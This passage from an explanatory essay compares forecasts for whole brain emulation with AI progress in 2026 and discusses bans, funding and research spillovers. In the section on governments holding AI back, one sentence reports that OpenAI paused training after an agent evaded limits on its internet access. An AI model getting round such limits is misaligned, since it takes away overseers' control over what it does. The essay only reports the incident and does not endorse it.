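To account for uncertainty, Sandberg's Monte Carlo model drew each unknown at random 100,000 times and counted the results. To estimate when the hardware would be available, each run drew the level of brain detail an emulation must include, with detailed electrical models of neurons in the middle of the range, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then calculated the year in which that budget would buy enough computing power to run one emulation at normal speed. Sandberg projected future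 computer prices by fitting S-shaped curves, which allow for progress to level off, to past prices.

He assumed that large-scale work on scanning would begin between 2014 and 2044 and take ten years, plus or minus ten. He assumed the neuroscience would begin in the same year as the scanning, but gave it a spread of 30 years because he found it the hardest part to estimate.

Half of the successful runs reached emulation before 2064, and only 2.4 per cent did so before 2040. Sandberg reran the simulation with an older set of computer prices, and again assuming that hardware improves at a steady exponential rate.

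| Assumption about hardware | Median date of successful runs | Middle half of successful runs | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None, since progress never stops |

The steady exponential gives the latest dates because it follows the long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

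The median of 2064 excludes the fifth of the model's runs in which computers never became good enough. With those runs included, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40 per cent, and it doesn't reach 50 per cent until about the early 2070s. The model also assumes that the scientific problems can be solved. Sandberg said that readers should be very sceptical of the results, since they mostly combine his own guesses.

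Two of those guesses now look dated, and correcting them would shift the forecast in opposite directions. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 per cent of Sandberg's main runs. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation needs about 20,000 H100s, which a project could rent for a year for about $350 million. If it is right about how much detail is necessary, the hardware for a first emulation already exists, and the date depends on scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg also allowed large-scale scanning to start as early as 2014, but nobody has yet begun to scan at close to the scale of a human brain. If that work starts between now and 2044, its average starting date moves from 2029 to 2035.

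Schons estimated his dates less formally, from interviews with more than 50 researchers and trends in the cost of each technology. He expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Both dates assume that researchers first emulate a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's. He calls these figures optimistic and writes that costs could easily be ten times as high. He adds that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the human date to the late 2090s.

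Schons is also forecasting a generic human emulation, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. If a generic emulation needed 25 years of experience to learn skilled work, one finished in 2048 would be ready in 2073 at human speed, or in 2053 at five times human speed. Schons considers preserving a particular person's memories a further and more speculative step.

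In May 2026 the Allen Institute said that human emulation will eventually happen and is probably a few decades away. The institute was presenting the State of Brain Emulation Report, which Schons led and an institute researcher co-wrote, so this isn't an independent estimate.

Earlier hopes for brain mapping already look too high. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a complete primate connectome in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer at a Princeton connectomics lab replied that even a mouse connectome in roughly a decade was somewhat optimistic. As of late 2026, nobody has a complete mouse connectome, so the engineer's forecast looks more accurate so far.

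In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) looked back at a 2014 book of essays in which neuroscientists described where their field was going. He concluded that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology. He also found that ambitious projects had sometimes been useful because they identified a capability worth having, even when their proposed method didn't work. The same could happen with emulation, if a method that nobody now favours turns out to be the one that scales.

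A new project at Stanford has a nearer date but a different aim. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), published in November, reports that researchers plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, and that there are doubts about whether the project will be feasible or useful. The result could be only a simulation, so even success might do little to bring emulation closer.

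### Advanced AI in late 2026

AI has been improving much faster than emulation. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its estimates for recent models downward by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer times.

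AI companies also use AI for a growing share of their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. In an outside test, however, reported in the July 2026 paper *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

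Forecasters disagree by decades about when the next advances will come. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, the list of questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, is one of the slow forecasts. The experts' median estimate of the chance of AGI before 2100 was 80 per cent, and their median arrival date, if it does arrive before then, was 2050. Together these imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Sandberg's model gives emulation the same chance by 2064, 14 years later.

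The survey also defined AI strictly, requiring it to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that could do most skilled mental work would probably arrive sooner. Even with this strict definition, the survey's date is only a few years after Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation. Emulation would come first only if it went about as well as Schons hopes and AI progressed no faster than the survey suggests.

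The two dates also depend on each other, which makes that combination less likely. If AI slowed down because chips stopped improving or machine learning reached a limit, neuron-tracing software and the computers that run emulations would probably improve more slowly too.

### If governments hold AI back

In September 2026 some AI company leaders called for slower development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the speed of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent evaded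 limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

The US government has been less willing to slow down. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*). Trump opposes stronger limits (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*).

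None of this amounts to a ban on advanced AI, and emulation would need one that lasted for decades. Even Schons's optimistic date is about 22 years away. A ban with a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about an even chance of lasting that long. With a 10 per cent yearly risk, its chance of lasting would fall to about one in ten. These rates are invented, and the real risk would probably rise over time because cheaper chips would make a secret AI project easier to run.

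The terms of the ban would also matter. Limiting large collections of AI chips might be the easiest way to enforce it, but each emulation would need about 20,000 of them. Inspectors would have to let emulation projects run computers that could also train an AI, and check what those computers were doing. A project would also need much better tracing software than Google's PATHFINDER, so the ban would have to allow research on narrow AI tools.

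### How fast advanced AI could build an emulation

The memo's author assumes that AI will probably come first and asks how quickly it could then produce an emulation. A superhuman AI could design experiments and correct brain maps almost immediately, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and tissue to absorb chemicals. The memo divides the work into three stages:

| Stage | Time with superhuman help | What takes the time |
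|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | Two to four batches of neurons, each needing 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing on mice | 2–4 months | Scanning at least one brain and comparing the model with real behaviour |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue |

The stages mostly have to be done in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The author's own estimate is about six months if everything works the first time and more than a year if it doesn't. A cautious project might test the method on monkeys first. The memo's summary gives a longer estimate of "several years".

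The shorter estimate depends on having 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, since the memo estimates that a human scan takes 16,000 microscope-years and the scan would have to finish in two to four months. The memo prices parts at $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope, for a total of $2.4 billion to $9.6 billion, which fits its rough budget of $10 billion. But even if an AI quickly designed the factories to make that many microscopes, people or robots would still have to build the factories. Two to four months is also a short time to test whether a model keeps learning correctly.

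This estimate is of little use for predicting how soon emulation could help a society without advanced AI, because an AI that could run the whole programme in a year could also do most of the skilled work the emulations were supposed to do, at far lower cost. The estimate would matter if a government trusted AI to do laboratory research but refused to let it run companies or treat patients. Emulations might then fill those jobs fairly soon, although the number of available chips would still limit how many could work.

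If the ban stopped AI before it reached that level, human researchers would have to do the work themselves. If the memo's author is right that working out the learning rules requires near-AGI help, such a ban could delay emulation far beyond Schons's date.

### What earlier funding could change

The memo also argues that spending on emulation now would save very little time. The author estimates that putting $100 million into the field before advanced AI arrives would bring emulation about three to nine days sooner, and $1 billion would bring it about half a month sooner. The savings are small because the slowest stage needs near-AGI help, and because AI would soon redo most of the earlier work better.

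To see whether a few days could matter, the author considers a ban on further AI development that might collapse at any time. Suppose that *h* is the monthly risk of collapse, emulation takes *T* months, and early funding saves *Δ* months. The chance that the ban collapses during the time saved, so that the funding makes a difference, is

V = e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ))

With *T* at 12 months and *Δ* at 0.3 months, this chance is at most about 0.9 per cent. It is lower if the ban is very stable, because the ban then lasts long enough for either project, or very unstable, because it then ends too soon for both. The author estimates 0.3 per cent, since the ban is unlikely to last for exactly the most favourable time.

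The author then assumes a 1 per cent chance both that emulations would be useful for safety and that the world would agree on a ban. If both were true, having emulations before the ban collapsed would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying the three numbers gives a risk reduction of about three in a million for $100 million.

The 1 per cent figure is the author's judgement and is not based on data. If the true figure were 10 per cent, the final result would be ten times as large. The figure also combines the chance of a ban with the chance that emulations would make AI safer, and the second is irrelevant to a society that wants emulations only for skilled work.

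The value of *T* matters more in a world without advanced AI. The memo's figure of 12 months is based on near-AGI help with the work. Without that help, human researchers might need 30 years with ordinary funding and 20 with very generous funding. If the ban also had a 4 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the same formula would give about a 15 per cent chance that the extra money makes the difference, some 16 times the memo's highest value. Early funding could then be well worthwhile, provided it really saves ten years.

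There is some reason to think that more money could bring emulation sooner. The memo accepts that AI-scale funding would help, and it puts current spending on emulation at probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Mint's *Big Tech’s spending spree is about far more than capex*. At that rate, they spend $30 billion, a plausible price for Schons's first human emulation, in about four weeks. davidad's plan, which assumed unlimited funding, aimed for uploads before 2040, nearly a decade before Schons's date.

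AI companies spend so much because they expect to sell the results, but at current hardware prices an emulation would cost far more to run than it earned. A ban on advanced AI might free engineers and computers for emulation, but investors would probably stay away until hardware became much cheaper, so governments would have to pay. However much funding they had, researchers would still have to emulate a fly brain first, then a mouse brain, then a human brain.

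### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Emulation research depends on AI tools, and it may also help people build advanced AI, as Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014). He warned that a push for emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which he thought might be especially unsafe. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole brain. Bostrom also pointed out that even if emulation came first, people would still face the dangers of AI when someone developed it later.

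The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* adds that researchers would learn to copy useful pieces of the brain long before they could copy a whole person, because some parts are much easier to study than others. Tools that could scan and model an entire brain could also model a small part of the cortex. If a project used machine learning to replace the parts it didn't understand, it would also show AI developers how to turn a partial brain model into something more capable.

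Secrecy could in theory prevent this, but the essay's author doubts that a project large enough to succeed could keep its results secret for many years. The author also reports that a neuroscientist at a company called Flourish hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm", and that the company has $500 million in funding. That is many times what the memo's author thinks the world spends on emulation in a year.

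The memo's author expects a much smaller effect. The author finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two of 20 major advances in deep learning since 1958, the idea of a neural network and a type of network for processing images. The second dates from 1989. The author guesses from this and from spending figures that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress. On that basis, $100 million for emulation research would bring advanced AI about a day closer.

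The essay attributes this record to the difficulty of neuroscience, which has made too little progress to give AI developers much to borrow. If so, the past is a poor guide to a project that was close to success. The memo's estimate is also for a modest grant. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $30 billion project would bring AI forward by about 300 days, but nobody knows whether it would. The memo's figure is the more convincing of the two for small grants, though it provides little evidence about a project large enough to produce a working human emulation.

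Byrnes argues that some brain research can avoid the problem. He thinks that the cortex and a few other regions run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits behind innate drives such as hunger and the social instincts. A map of the cortex would mainly show what one brain had learned, and little about how it learned. Researchers have already published so much about the cortex's structure that he expects a complete map to add only slightly to what AI developers could use.

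He expects far more from a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where researchers have studied few of the circuits in detail. Such a map might help explain how human brains produce compassion, which could be useful to anyone trying to give an AI good motives. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, pointing out that the cubic-millimetre samples of cortex mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

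But Byrnes defends only the mapping. He thinks anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build a brain-like AI, and somebody would probably do so first. The AI's builders could replace any part they didn't understand with an artificial one, while an emulation project would have to reproduce the original. Emulation might also need data that a wiring map leaves out, or a way to convert a person's memories into a form that suits computer chips. If a complete human connectome already existed when researchers worked out how the brain learns, he thinks emulation might arrive almost as soon as brain-like AI.

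A project that followed Byrnes's advice would therefore produce a map of the brain but no emulated workers. An emulation has to learn to do most skilled jobs, and Byrnes hopes researchers will take as long as possible to discover how the brain learns. If AI research had stalled, that discovery might restart it, as Koene hopes, and the resulting AI could do the skilled work before any emulation was ready. If governments were holding AI back, they would have to enforce the ban more strictly as the emulation project progressed, because more people would know how to build the banned AI.
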